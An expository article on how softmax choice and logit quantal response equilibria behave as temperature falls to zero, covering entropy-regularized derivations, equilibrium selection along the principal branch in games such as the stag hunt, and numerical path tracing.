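# Zero-temperature limits of quantal response and softmax policies

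## What softmax choice is and what happens as its temperature falls

A softmax policy chooses actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen. A number called the temperature sets how much more likely they are. At a high temperature, all actions are nearly equally likely, and near zero, the policy almost always chooses an action with the highest value. Economists use the rule to model people who make mistakes, and engineers use it to train reinforcement-learning agents and run language models.

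Much of the theory of rational choice concerns an agent that always takes a best action. Treating this agent as a softmax agent at temperature zero is often harmless. However, there may be several optimal policies or equilibria at temperature zero, and softmax behavior approaches only some of them as the temperature falls. A policy at a small positive temperature can also behave quite differently from the maximizer it approaches.

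### The rule and where it came from

Write v(a) for the value of action a and T for the temperature, a positive number. The softmax policy s takes action a with probability

s(a) = exp(v(a)/T) / Σ exp(v(b)/T),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Game theorists usually work with the reciprocal λ = 1/T, the precision. An argmax policy, by contrast, only ever takes an action of highest value. If one action is strictly best there is exactly one argmax policy. If several tie there are infinitely many, since any way of splitting the probability among the tied actions will do.

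Dividing one softmax probability by another gives the odds between two actions:

s(a)/s(b) = exp((v(a) − v(b))/T).

Softmax choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between action values divided by the temperature T. With two actions whose values differ by T, softmax chooses the better one 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2T and 99.3% for a gap of 5T. Temperature has the same units as value, so a temperature is low only relative to the gaps, and doubling every value has the same effect as halving T.

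Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, trace the function to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and credit its name, a blend of "soft" and "argmax", mostly to Bridle. Luce's simplest model, from 1959, grew out of experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. It set the probability of choosing an option equal to that option's share of the total intensity. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that as a model of economic choice, this ratio rule fails when payoffs are negative, and its probabilities change when a constant is added to every payoff. For example, payoffs of 1 and 2 give probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, while payoffs of 11 and 12 give nearly equal probabilities. Exponentiating the payoffs before computing the shares fixes both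 problems. Economists call this the logit rule, and McFadden applied it in the 1970s to decisions such as the choice of a commuting route.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, then built an equilibrium theory for players who choose in this way. According to Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the idea instead entered reinforcement learning through the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrated behavior. Many policies can be optimal for one reward function, so researchers needed a way to choose among them. The version that rewards randomness directly became known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

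Softmax can also describe an agent that doesn't randomize but always picks the action with the highest perceived value. Each perceived value is the true value plus an independent error from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve from the statistics of extremes) with a spread proportional to T. As Gao and Pavel note, the chance that a given action has the highest perceived value is exactly its softmax probability.

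### Softmax as the solution of a trade-off

The exponential form looks arbitrary until one sees which problem it solves. Suppose an agent begins with a reference policy r, a default way of acting, and pays a price for leaving it. The usual measure of how far a policy p has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖r) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/r(a)),

which is zero when p equals r and positive otherwise. The agent picks p to maximize

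Σ p(a)v(a) − T·KL(p‖r),

that is, expected value minus a KL penalty with the temperature as its price.

To solve this, let Z = Σ r(b) exp(v(b)/T) and define s(a) = r(a) exp(v(a)/T)/Z, the softmax policy weighted by the reference. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives v(a) = T ln(s(a)/r(a)) + T ln Z. Put that expression in place of v(a) in the objective. The terms in r cancel, and what remains is

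T ln Z − T·KL(p‖s).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero when p = s and negative for every other policy. So s is the unique maximizer, and T ln Z is the highest score any policy can reach.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach the same solution from physics, with a free energy as the objective. They interpret the penalty as the resources used in the thinking that turns a prior habit into a considered choice. As T grows without bound, their agent has no resources for thinking and acts on its prior.

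Now let the reference be uniform over n actions, so that r(a) = 1/n. Then KL(p‖r) = ln n − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. The constant ln n makes no difference to which p is best, so the agent in effect maximizes

Σ p(a)v(a) + T·H(p).

This is the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and the plain softmax rule we began with maximizes the score that includes it. The maximum score is T ln Σ exp(v(a)/T), the "log-sum-exp" of the values. Recent work still starts from this result. For example, *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) states it as Proposition 3.1.

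### Three actions, two of them tied

Take actions A and B, each worth 1, and action C, worth 0. Let the reference policy be lopsided, with probability 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on the bad action C. The formula above gives these probabilities:

| T | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.483 | 0.356 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.623 | 0.169 |
| 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.743 | 0.010 |
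| limit at zero | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 |

As the temperature falls, the probability of C goes to zero, but the ratio between A and B stays the same because the gap between them is zero, and dividing zero by any temperature still gives zero. B starts three times as likely as A and remains so. The zero-temperature limit is therefore the reference policy restricted to the best actions and rescaled to sum to one, which Jhaveri and colleagues call the optimality-filtered reference. It is uniform over the best actions only if the reference gives those actions equal probability, as a uniform reference does. Ortega and Braun write their low-temperature limit for a single best action, so it doesn't depend on the reference as it would if several actions tied for best.

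If the reference gives an action probability zero, the penalty for using that action is infinite at every positive temperature, so the agent gives it probability zero too, however low the temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example in which the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, the reference is uniform, and the reward is 1 for choosing exactly one half and 0 otherwise. The uniform reference gives one half probability zero, so the regularized agent earns nothing at any positive temperature or in the limit, even though a reward of 1 is available.

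### Two bounds on the cost of randomness

We can measure how close a softmax agent is to a maximizer at a given temperature by comparing their values or their actions, and the two measures can differ widely. Both assume n actions and a uniform reference distribution.

Let v° be the highest value. Since s maximizes expected value plus T times entropy, it scores at least as well as the policy that always takes a best action, and that policy has entropy zero. Hence

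v° ≤ Σ s(a)v(a) + T·H(s).

The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most ln n, so the expected shortfall, v° minus the softmax agent's expected value, is at most T ln n. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language-model agents, proves the bound by this argument. The bound does not depend on the sizes of the values. By a similar comparison, if a non-uniform reference r gives the best actions total probability q, the shortfall is at most T ln(1/q), which is about 14T when q is one in a million.

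For the second bound, let g be the gap between the best value and the next best. The denominator of the softmax formula is at least exp(v°/T), since that is one of its terms. Each non-best action therefore has probability at most exp(−g/T). There are at most n − 1 such actions, so together their probability is at most

(n − 1) exp(−g/T).

This falls much faster than T ln n as T goes to zero, but only once T is well below g.

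Consider 100 actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0.99, at T = 0.01. The first bound caps the shortfall at 0.046, and the true figure is just under 0.01. The second bound is about 36, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The agent gets nearly the optimal value on average, but it takes the best action less than 3% of the time. At T = 0.001, it takes the best action more than 99.5% of the time. Whether an agent "approximately maximizes" therefore depends largely on whether we measure the value it gets or how often it takes the best action.

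### When the gap moves with the temperature

So far, the values have stayed fixed as T fell, but in many settings they change with T. In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they are softmax agents too. In planning over many steps, the value of a current action depends on the agent's later choices, which it makes at the same temperature.

The odds formula still holds at each T, but the gap is now a function g(T), so the limiting odds depend on the ratio g(T)/T. Suppose that two actions become tied in the limit, so that g(T) goes to zero, and that the reference is uniform. If the gap shrinks like the square root of T, the ratio goes to infinity and the better action's probability goes to 1. If the gap is 2T, the ratio is always 2 and the split stays at about 88 to 12. If the gap shrinks like T², the ratio goes to zero and the split becomes even. The limiting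 values are the same in all three cases, but the limiting policies differ. The values at zero temperature determine which actions can keep positive probability in the limit, but not how much each one gets.

Jhaveri and colleagues identify the same difficulty in reinforcement learning. Under their stated conditions, the values of the regularized problem differ from their limits by an amount of order T, which vanishes as T approaches zero. But the policy depends on the values divided by T, and the error divided by T need not vanish.

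### Games: the limit is always a Nash equilibrium

A strategy in a game is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Equivalently, each player puts probability only on actions that are best against the others' strategies. In a logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE), each player instead follows a softmax policy on expected payoffs, computed against the others' actual strategies. Each player's noise affects everyone's expected payoffs, so the strategies must be determined together. Goeree and colleagues describe a logit QRE as a fixed point of noisy responses, just as a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of exact ones. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one logit QRE exists.

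McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if a sequence of logit QREs converges as the temperature T falls to zero, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, attribute this to "standard continuity arguments". Suppose that in the limit some player has an action a that is not a best reply, because another action b has an expected payoff higher by some amount d > 0. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the players' probabilities, so for all equilibria far enough along the sequence, b's expected payoff exceeds a's by at least d/2. The probability of a is then at most exp(−d/(2T)), which goes to zero as T does. The limit therefore puts no probability on any action that is not a best reply, for any player, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

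The proof covers actions whose gaps in value do not shrink to zero, but not actions that tie in the limit. With fixed values and a uniform reference, a softmax policy becomes uniform over the best actions as the temperature falls. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating road traffic, makes the same claim for games in Remark II.5. The claim can fail there because the values come from the equilibrium at precision λ and so change as λ grows.

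A small congestion game, adapted from one that Goeree and colleagues use to illustrate Luce's ratio rule, is enough to refute it. Two players each choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 pays 1.25 to a player who is alone there and 0.25 if both come. If the other player goes to location 1 with probability p, going there is worth 1.25 − p, and the gap between the locations is 0.75 − p. The only Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy has p = 0.75, where the two locations are equally good. The logit QRE in which they use the same strategy solves ln(p/(1 − p)) = (0.75 − p)/T:

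| T | Probability of location 1 | Value gap | Gap / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.676 | 0.074 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.740 | 0.010 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.749 | 0.001 | 1.09 |
| limit at zero | 0.750 | 0 | 1.10 |

The gap shrinks with the temperature, and the ratio of the gap to the temperature approaches ln 3, about 1.10, which is the value that odds of three to one require. The rule "uniform over the best actions" gives the wrong answer under either reading of "best". It predicts one half if "best" means best in the limit, because both locations qualify, and one if it means best at each positive temperature, because only location 1 qualifies. Neither prediction is even a Nash equilibrium when both players follow it.

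The converse of the theorem is also false, because some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit QREs. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical Equilibrium*, discuss a game of Roger Myerson's in which two players each get 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. But the first action is never worse than the second, so a softmax player takes it at least half the time at every temperature, and no sequence of logit QREs can approach that equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore describe the limits as a subset of the Nash equilibria, and show that in almost all games the logit QREs also select a single equilibrium.

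### Singular limits

Physicists and mathematicians call a limit singular when behavior at the limit differs in kind from behavior at every nearby value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* illustrates this with the equation εx² + x − 9 = 0. For every small positive ε it has two roots, but at ε = 0 it has only x = 9, because the other root goes to minus infinity as ε approaches 0. Berry's *Singular Limits* (2002) gives an everyday example. Finding half a maggot in a bitten apple is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, but finding no maggot at all is not the worst case.

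The softmax rule has a limit of this kind wherever actions tie. With two actions and a gap g, the first action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). At any positive temperature this is a smooth function of g, but its slope at g = 0 is 1/(4T), which grows without bound as T falls. At zero temperature the probability jumps from zero for negative g to one for positive g, and is undetermined at g = 0. The limit at the tie therefore depends on the order in which T and g go to zero. If T goes to zero first and g then falls to zero from above, the limit is one. In the reverse order it is one half. If the two shrink together, the limit can be any number in between, such as the three quarters in the congestion game above. Expected value has no such jump, since the shortfall is never more than T ln 2 whatever the gap.

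Even without ties, a softmax policy with a uniform reference takes every available action with positive probability at every positive temperature, whereas an argmax policy never takes an inferior action. With two actions and a gap of 10T, the softmax policy takes the inferior one with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An agent that faces this choice 100,000 times should expect to take the inferior action four or five times.

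## A coordination game in which falling temperature leads to the safer equilibrium

In a coordination game, unlike the congestion game above, players do best by making matching choices, and there is usually more than one match to settle on. In the stag hunt, the classic example, two hunters each decide, without talking, whether to hunt stag or hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

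If the other hunter goes for stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only when p is above 0.75. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both hunt stag with probability 0.75. Each hunter's expected payoff is 4 in the first and 3 in the other two.

### Solving for the temperature instead of the strategy

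In any logit QRE of this game the two hunters must play alike. A hunter's probability of stag is an increasing function of the other's, so if the first hunter chose stag less often than the second, the second would be facing the less willing partner and would have to choose stag less often than the first, which is a contradiction. A single number p therefore describes both, and it satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4p − 3).

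No simple formula gives p for a chosen λ, but the reverse is easy:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (4p − 3).

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, use the same device for two-player, two-action games in general, reading the temperatures off the equilibrium. Here it gives the whole picture. Start from uniform play, p = 0.5, where the formula gives λ = 0, and let p fall:

| Probability of stag | λ | T = 1/λ |
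|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 3.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 2.31 | 0.43 |
| limit: all hare | infinite | 0 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, stag is worth 2 and hare 3, so once payoffs affect their choices at all, both hunters choose hare more often than stag. That makes stag worth less, so they choose hare even more often. At a temperature of about 1.2, still larger than the difference of 1 between the two pure equilibria's payoffs, they choose hare nine times in ten.

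Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 the formula gives a negative λ, so there are no logit QREs in that range. Above 0.75 it turns positive again, and a second curve appears. On this curve λ is never less than about 3.59, which it reaches at p ≈ 0.925. Any larger λ has two equilibria on the curve, in addition to the one near all-hare:

| λ | T | Lower p on the second curve | Upper p on the second curve |
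|---|---|---|---|
| 3.59 | 0.28 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.829 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.782 | 0.99995 |
| limit | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two meet at a fold, where the curve turns back on itself and a pair of equilibria appears as λ rises. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) gives the general condition for such a point. In this game, it means that if one hunter's p changes slightly and the other hunter responds, the first hunter's response to that is a change equal to the original one. Each softmax response has slope 4λp(1 − p), which equals 1 at λ = 3.59 and p = 0.925.

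All three Nash equilibria of the stag hunt are thus approachable, meaning that each is the limit of some sequence of logit QREs. But the path that starts from uniform play leads only to all-hare. Two hunters could be in a QRE near all-stag at T = 0.2, but they could not have reached it by starting from uniform play and moving continuously through equilibria as the temperature fell.

### The principal branch

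McKelvey and Palfrey called the path from uniform play the principal branch, and proposed using its endpoint to select one Nash equilibrium from many. They proved that this selects a single equilibrium in generic games, that is, for all payoffs outside a set of measure zero.

The logit equations have one more unknown than there are equations, because λ is free to vary, so their solutions normally form smooth curves. These curves can't end at a finite λ above 0. The only solution at λ = 0 is uniform play, so the curve that starts there can't return to λ = 0. It must continue to infinite λ, where it converges to a single Nash equilibrium. Any other curve that extends to infinite λ must do so at both ends, so it joins two Nash equilibria and turns back somewhere between them. In the stag hunt, the second curve joins all-stag to the mixed equilibrium and turns back at λ = 3.59.

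This argument gives no reason to expect the branch to end at an equilibrium with high payoffs. In the stag hunt, it ends at the equilibrium where each hunter gets 3, although each would get 4 at another equilibrium.

### Risk dominance and a theorem that needed correcting

All-hare is what John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the risk-dominant equilibrium. Each pure equilibrium of a 2×2 coordination game has a product, found by multiplying what each player would lose by abandoning it alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons all-stag loses 1, and one who abandons all-hare loses 3, so the products are 1 and 9. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin.

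Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, stated that the principal branch converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium in 2×2 games. The theorem was meant to cover more than softmax, as it assumed only monotonicity. Under this assumption, a player takes actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and so takes two actions equally often only when their expected payoffs are equal.

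In the stag hunt, the hunters favour hare just after λ = 0, so p is below one half. To rise above one half, the path would have to cross p = 0.5 at some positive λ. Monotonicity would then require stag and hare to have equal expected payoffs against a fifty-fifty partner, which they don't. The path therefore stays below one half, where the only Nash equilibrium is all-hare. The same argument works whenever the players' preferred actions against a uniformly random opponent belong to the same equilibrium. It uses only the sign of the payoff gap, so the exact form of the noise doesn't matter.

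In an asymmetric game, however, the two players may initially lean in opposite directions, and the argument then gives no region that the path must stay in. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, showed that the general claim is wrong and traced the error to Turocy's assumption that both players lean the same way, which is a stronger condition than risk dominance. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) published the correction in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*.

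Suppose Ann and Bob each choose Left or Right and get nothing unless they match. Matching on Left gives Ann 4 and Bob 3, while matching on Right gives Ann 9 and Bob 1. The products of their payoffs are 12 for Left and 9 for Right, so Left is risk-dominant. Against a uniform partner, Ann prefers Right by 2.5 and Bob prefers Left by only 1. Because Ann's preference is stronger, her choices sharpen first at a common temperature. At λ ≈ 0.44 she plays Left only a quarter of the time, which leaves Bob exactly indifferent. At λ = 0.5 Ann plays Left 19% of the time and Bob 47%, so both favour Right. To favour Left again, Bob would have to pass through indifference again. That requires him to play Left half the time while Ann plays it a quarter of the time, which happens only at λ ≈ 0.44. The branch therefore ends at Right, even though Left is risk-dominant.

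Multiplying Bob's payoffs by four, to 12 and 4, leaves his incentives and the Nash equilibria unchanged. Left is still risk-dominant because both products grow by the same factor. But Bob's choices now sharpen faster than Ann's as λ rises. At λ ≈ 0.20 he plays Left 69% of the time, which makes Ann indifferent, and at higher λ both favour Left all the way to the limit. Rescaling one player's payoffs has reversed the selection because softmax choices at a common temperature depend on the scale of each player's payoffs, which doesn't affect risk dominance.

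Only a weaker version of the theorem holds, which gives a sufficient condition. It uses the sum of the two players' payoff gaps between Left and Right, each calculated against a uniform opponent. Zhang proves that if this sum and the Harsanyi-Selten products favour the same equilibrium, the branch goes to that equilibrium. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, derive the same conditions differently, by mapping every equilibrium that could arise when both players share some well-behaved noise rule. Whenever their conditions determine the outcome, the branch reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the first version of Ann and Bob's game, the sum favours Right and the products favour Left, so the conditions don't determine which equilibrium the branch reaches.

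For such cases Zhang and Hofbauer offer a rule of thumb. In games like this one, where failing to match gives a payoff of zero, the equilibrium selected under one form of noise is the one with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. Zhang's calculations show that changing the form of noise moves the boundary between the two outcomes very little, so the rule is a good guide to softmax too. The sums are 3.7 for Left and 4 for Right in the first version, and 5.5 for Left and 5 for Right in the second, which agrees with the paths just traced.

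### More than two actions

Only partial results are known beyond 2×2 games, and several natural guesses fail. Zhang shows that if the branch selects an equilibrium in a symmetric game, all players use the same strategy in that equilibrium. In two-player symmetric games, a demanding but sufficient condition for an action to be selected is that it earns more than each other action against an opponent who mixes evenly over the actions in a set, for every set that contains both.

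Being the best reply to an opponent who plays the same action at least half the time is not sufficient, although many other theories of equilibrium selection pick such an action. Nor is being the best reply to uniform play. Zhang gives a symmetric game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
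| Action 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Action 1 passes the first test and action 3 passes the second. The computed branch ends at action 2.

The selection can also turn on actions that nobody should ever take. Give the hunters a third option, driving game toward the partner. Let driving pay exactly 1 less than hunting stag whatever the partner does, and let stag pay 9 against a partner who drives. Hare still pays 3, and the original payoffs are untouched:

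| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare | Partner drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drive | 3 | −1 | 8 |

Driving is strictly worse than stag in every column, so it plays no part in any Nash equilibrium, but adding it makes the branch end at all-stag. Let d and h be the probabilities of driving and of hare. Driving's payoff exceeds hare's by 5d − 4h, which is positive whenever d = h, so the branch can't cross from d > h to d < h. It starts out on the side where d is larger, so h stays below d. Since driving's payoff is always 1 less than stag's, d shrinks toward zero as λ grows, and h must do the same. The construction follows a theorem by Zhang that adding one suitably chosen dominated action to a two-player symmetric game can make any strict symmetric equilibrium the end of the branch.

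Even relabelling actions can change which equilibrium the path reaches. If "hunt stag" is listed four times under different names, a hunter who picks uniformly from the list hunts stag 80% of the time. That is above the 75% at which stag becomes the better choice, so the path goes to all-stag. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) treats this kind of dependence as a framing effect and illustrates it with a coordination game that has either one or two outside options. Dependence on the number of listed actions looks bad in a theory of what perfectly rational players should do, but it may be less of a problem in a description of people. Zhang points to experiments by Cooper and colleagues in which strictly dominated actions influenced which equilibrium the subjects settled on.

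### A fork instead of a path

The word "generic" excludes some very simple games. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With p the probability of A, the gap between the actions is 2p − 1, and a logit QRE satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(2p − 1).

Uniform play solves this equation at every λ because both sides are zero. If followed straight ahead, the principal branch stays at p = 0.5 and leads to the mixed equilibrium, in which the players fail to coordinate half the time. At λ = 2, two more curves split off from it, one on each side, and lead to the two pure equilibria. On the upper curve, p is 0.6 at λ = 2.03, 0.9 at λ = 2.75 and 0.99 at λ = 4.69. The lower curve is its mirror image. Because all three curves meet at λ = 2, all three equilibria are connected to uniform play, and that connection no longer selects just one.

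If the payoff for matching on A is 1.01 instead of 1, the fork splits into two separate curves. The branch from uniform play now bends upward, passing p = 0.6 at λ = 1.97 and p = 0.9 at λ = 2.72, and ends at A. The rest of the fork forms a second curve with a fold at λ ≈ 2.07, where p is about 0.40. If the payoff is 0.99, the branch from uniform play ends at B instead. Even an arbitrarily small change in this payoff moves the branch's endpoint from p = 1/2 to p = 1 or p = 0.

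Harris, McCallum and Harré prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that the number of logit QREs in a two-player, two-action game changes only at folds and cusps. A cusp is a point where two lines of folds meet. The fork at λ = 2 with no bonus is a cusp, and with a small bonus on either side, only a fold remains.

Exceptional games are not always rare in practice, because people often write down symmetric games. The congestion game of the previous section has a fork at λ ≈ 4.28, where two curves leave the symmetric path and lead to the equilibria in which the players take different locations. Changing the payoffs does not remove the fork if the game stays symmetric and of the same kind. Zhang estimates that a quarter of all symmetric 2×2 games have this problem, and deals with it by tracing only the equilibria in which both players behave alike.

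### How a computer follows the path

Most games have no formula like the one for the stag hunt, so finding where the branch ends requires tracing it numerically. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, does this with a method based on Turocy's paper. The method repeatedly guesses the next point on the branch and then corrects the guess.

Take the stag hunt again, starting at λ = 0 and p = 0.5. The equilibrium equation says that ln(p/(1 − p)) − λ(4p − 3) must stay at zero. Differentiating it gives the direction in which the path leaves the current point:

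(1/(p(1 − p)) − 4λ) dp = (4p − 3) dλ.

At the starting point this reduces to 4 dp = −dλ, so p should fall by 0.1 when λ rises by 0.4. This predictor step lands at p = 0.4, which is a little off because the path curves. The corrector step then holds λ at 0.4 and applies Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equation with its straight-line approximation and solves that. It moves p to 0.3398 and then to 0.3426, which is correct to four decimal places. From there the program computes a new direction and repeats both steps. Gambit starts with much shorter steps, 0.03 by default, and lengthens or shortens them by up to a tenth each time, depending on how quickly Newton's method converges. By default, it stops when λ reaches a million.

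Gambit measures its steps along the curve rather than in λ because the curve can fold. At a fold, the bracket on the left of the last equation is zero, so λ momentarily stops changing while p keeps moving. Even the principal branch can have folds. Suppose the hunters start from a reference policy that hunts stag 74% of the time, rather than from uniform play, and weight their softmax choices by it. As λ rises to 1.070, p falls to 0.63. Then λ has to go back down to 1.037 while p falls to about 0.41, after which λ rises for good as p goes to zero. A program that could only raise λ would lose the path at 1.070, and the nearest equilibrium it could find would be at p ≈ 0.25. The curve alone does not show what learning agents do at such a fold.

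Deciding where to stop tracing a curve is harder when it ends at a mixed equilibrium. The distance to a pure equilibrium such as all-stag shrinks exponentially in λ, but the distance to the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium at p = 0.75 shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ, so p is still about 0.765 at λ = 20. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026), which fits logit QREs to observed play, therefore traces the branch beyond λ = 20 and accepts a mixed Nash equilibrium as its limit only if the distance to it passes a set of convergence checks.

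Games played in stages raise a different problem, the number of plans. The definition used so far applies softmax to complete plans, each of which specifies an action for every situation that might come up. A player who may face ten separate situations with two actions in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and one who may face thirty has more than a billion. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games via a Sequence-Form Variant*, avoids listing them by working with sequences, the strings of a player's own actions that lead to each point in the game. There is one sequence per action plus an empty one, so these two players have 21 and 61 sequences. Each player maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy term built up from the separate decisions, and Hou proves that the solutions correspond exactly to the logit QREs over complete plans at the same λ. The result holds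 for any finite game in which players never forget what they have seen or done.

Hou's path can also start from any strategies that give every action positive probability, and the choice of start can matter as much as the game. In the stag hunt, a common starting probability of stag below 0.75 leads to all-hare, and one above 0.75 leads to all-stag. The path can't cross 0.75 because the two actions have the same expected payoff there, so the softmax rule returns the starting probability. To get past points where the path forks, the method adds a small arbitrary term to the equations that vanishes at both ends of the path. This term serves the same purpose as the extra 0.01 in the matching game, where the term's sign would determine whether the path leads to A or B. Hou's numerical tests, on three small games with randomly chosen starting points, all converged to Nash equilibria. The tests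 don't measure how much time the compact form saves on a game too large to write out as plans.

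## Games with ties, where some equilibria are never reached

In the stag hunt, every Nash equilibrium is approachable, and the principal branch only determines which one the players reach from uniform play. Some games also have Nash equilibria that no sequence of logit QREs approaches. *A statistical theory of equilibrium in games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) proposed discarding such equilibria. In the examples below, each depends on a tie between two actions that holds only if the other players make no mistakes, but softmax players always make some. As λ grows, their mistakes become rarer, but they also respond to smaller payoff differences, and the limit depends on which of these changes happens faster.

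### Two games with a weakly dominated action

Velez and Brown compare two small games in which player 1 has a weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some other action and is sometimes worse. The first is Myerson's game from the opening section, in which the players get 1 only if both choose their first action. The second action is dominated, and its probability goes to zero as λ grows. The first action's advantage in expected payoff equals the probability that the other player also chooses their first action. That probability is at least one half, so the odds in favour of the first action are at least exp(λ/2). At λ = 3, each player takes the second action less than 6% of the time.

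In the second game, the dominated action survives. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Risky | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does. Safe always gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and Risky gives 2 as well unless player 2 chooses Right. If player 2 is certain to choose Left, both actions give player 1 the same payoff, so every mix of Safe and Risky, paired with Left, is a Nash equilibrium.

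Let x be the probability of Safe and y the probability of Right. Safe is better than Risky by 2y, and Left is better than Right by 3 − 2x, so a logit QRE satisfies

ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2λy and ln((1 − y)/y) = λ(3 − 2x).

Solving these at several precisions gives:

| λ | Probability of Right | Gap between Safe and Risky | λ × gap | Probability of Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |
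| 0.25 | 0.383 | 0.766 | 0.192 | 0.548 |
| 0.7 | 0.215 | 0.430 | 0.301 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.504 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

As λ rises from zero, player 1 at first chooses Risky less often, because λ grows faster than the payoff gap between Safe and Risky shrinks. Beyond λ ≈ 0.7 the gap shrinks faster, and player 1 moves back toward choosing each action with equal probability. Right gives player 2 at least 1 less than Left, so y is at most exp(−λ), and λ times the gap is at most 2λ exp(−λ). This bound goes to zero, so the odds between Safe and Risky go to one. The bound holds in every logit QRE, so the only approachable Nash equilibrium in this game is the one with x = 1/2. In the limit player 1 chooses Risky half the time, although it is strictly the worse action at every positive temperature.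 Player 2 then gets 2.5 on average, instead of the 2 that Safe would give.

The result assumes that both players become precise at similar rates. For player 1 to keep playing Safe 75% of the time, 2λy would have to stay at ln 3, where λ is player 1's precision and y is the probability that player 2 plays Right. If player 2's precision is 10, y is about exp(−15), so player 1's precision would have to be about 1.8 million.

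### Comparison with trembling-hand perfection

Game theorists usually rule out weakly dominated actions. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, does so by supposing that players may make mistakes. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of strategies that give every action some probability, but give actions that are not best replies only a vanishingly small one. A weakly dominated action is never a best reply to an opponent who plays every action with some probability, so a perfect equilibrium never includes it. In the game above, only Safe with Left is perfect, and only the even mix of Safe and Risky with Left is approachable, so no equilibrium meets both criteria. They disagree because Selten's players respond fully to any difference in payoff, however small, while softmax players hardly respond to differences much smaller than the temperature.

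As Velez and Brown point out, McKelvey and Palfrey had already given an example of a logit limit with weakly dominated actions. In it each player has three actions, and the payoffs to either player can be written as follows, with A any positive number:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | A | 1 |

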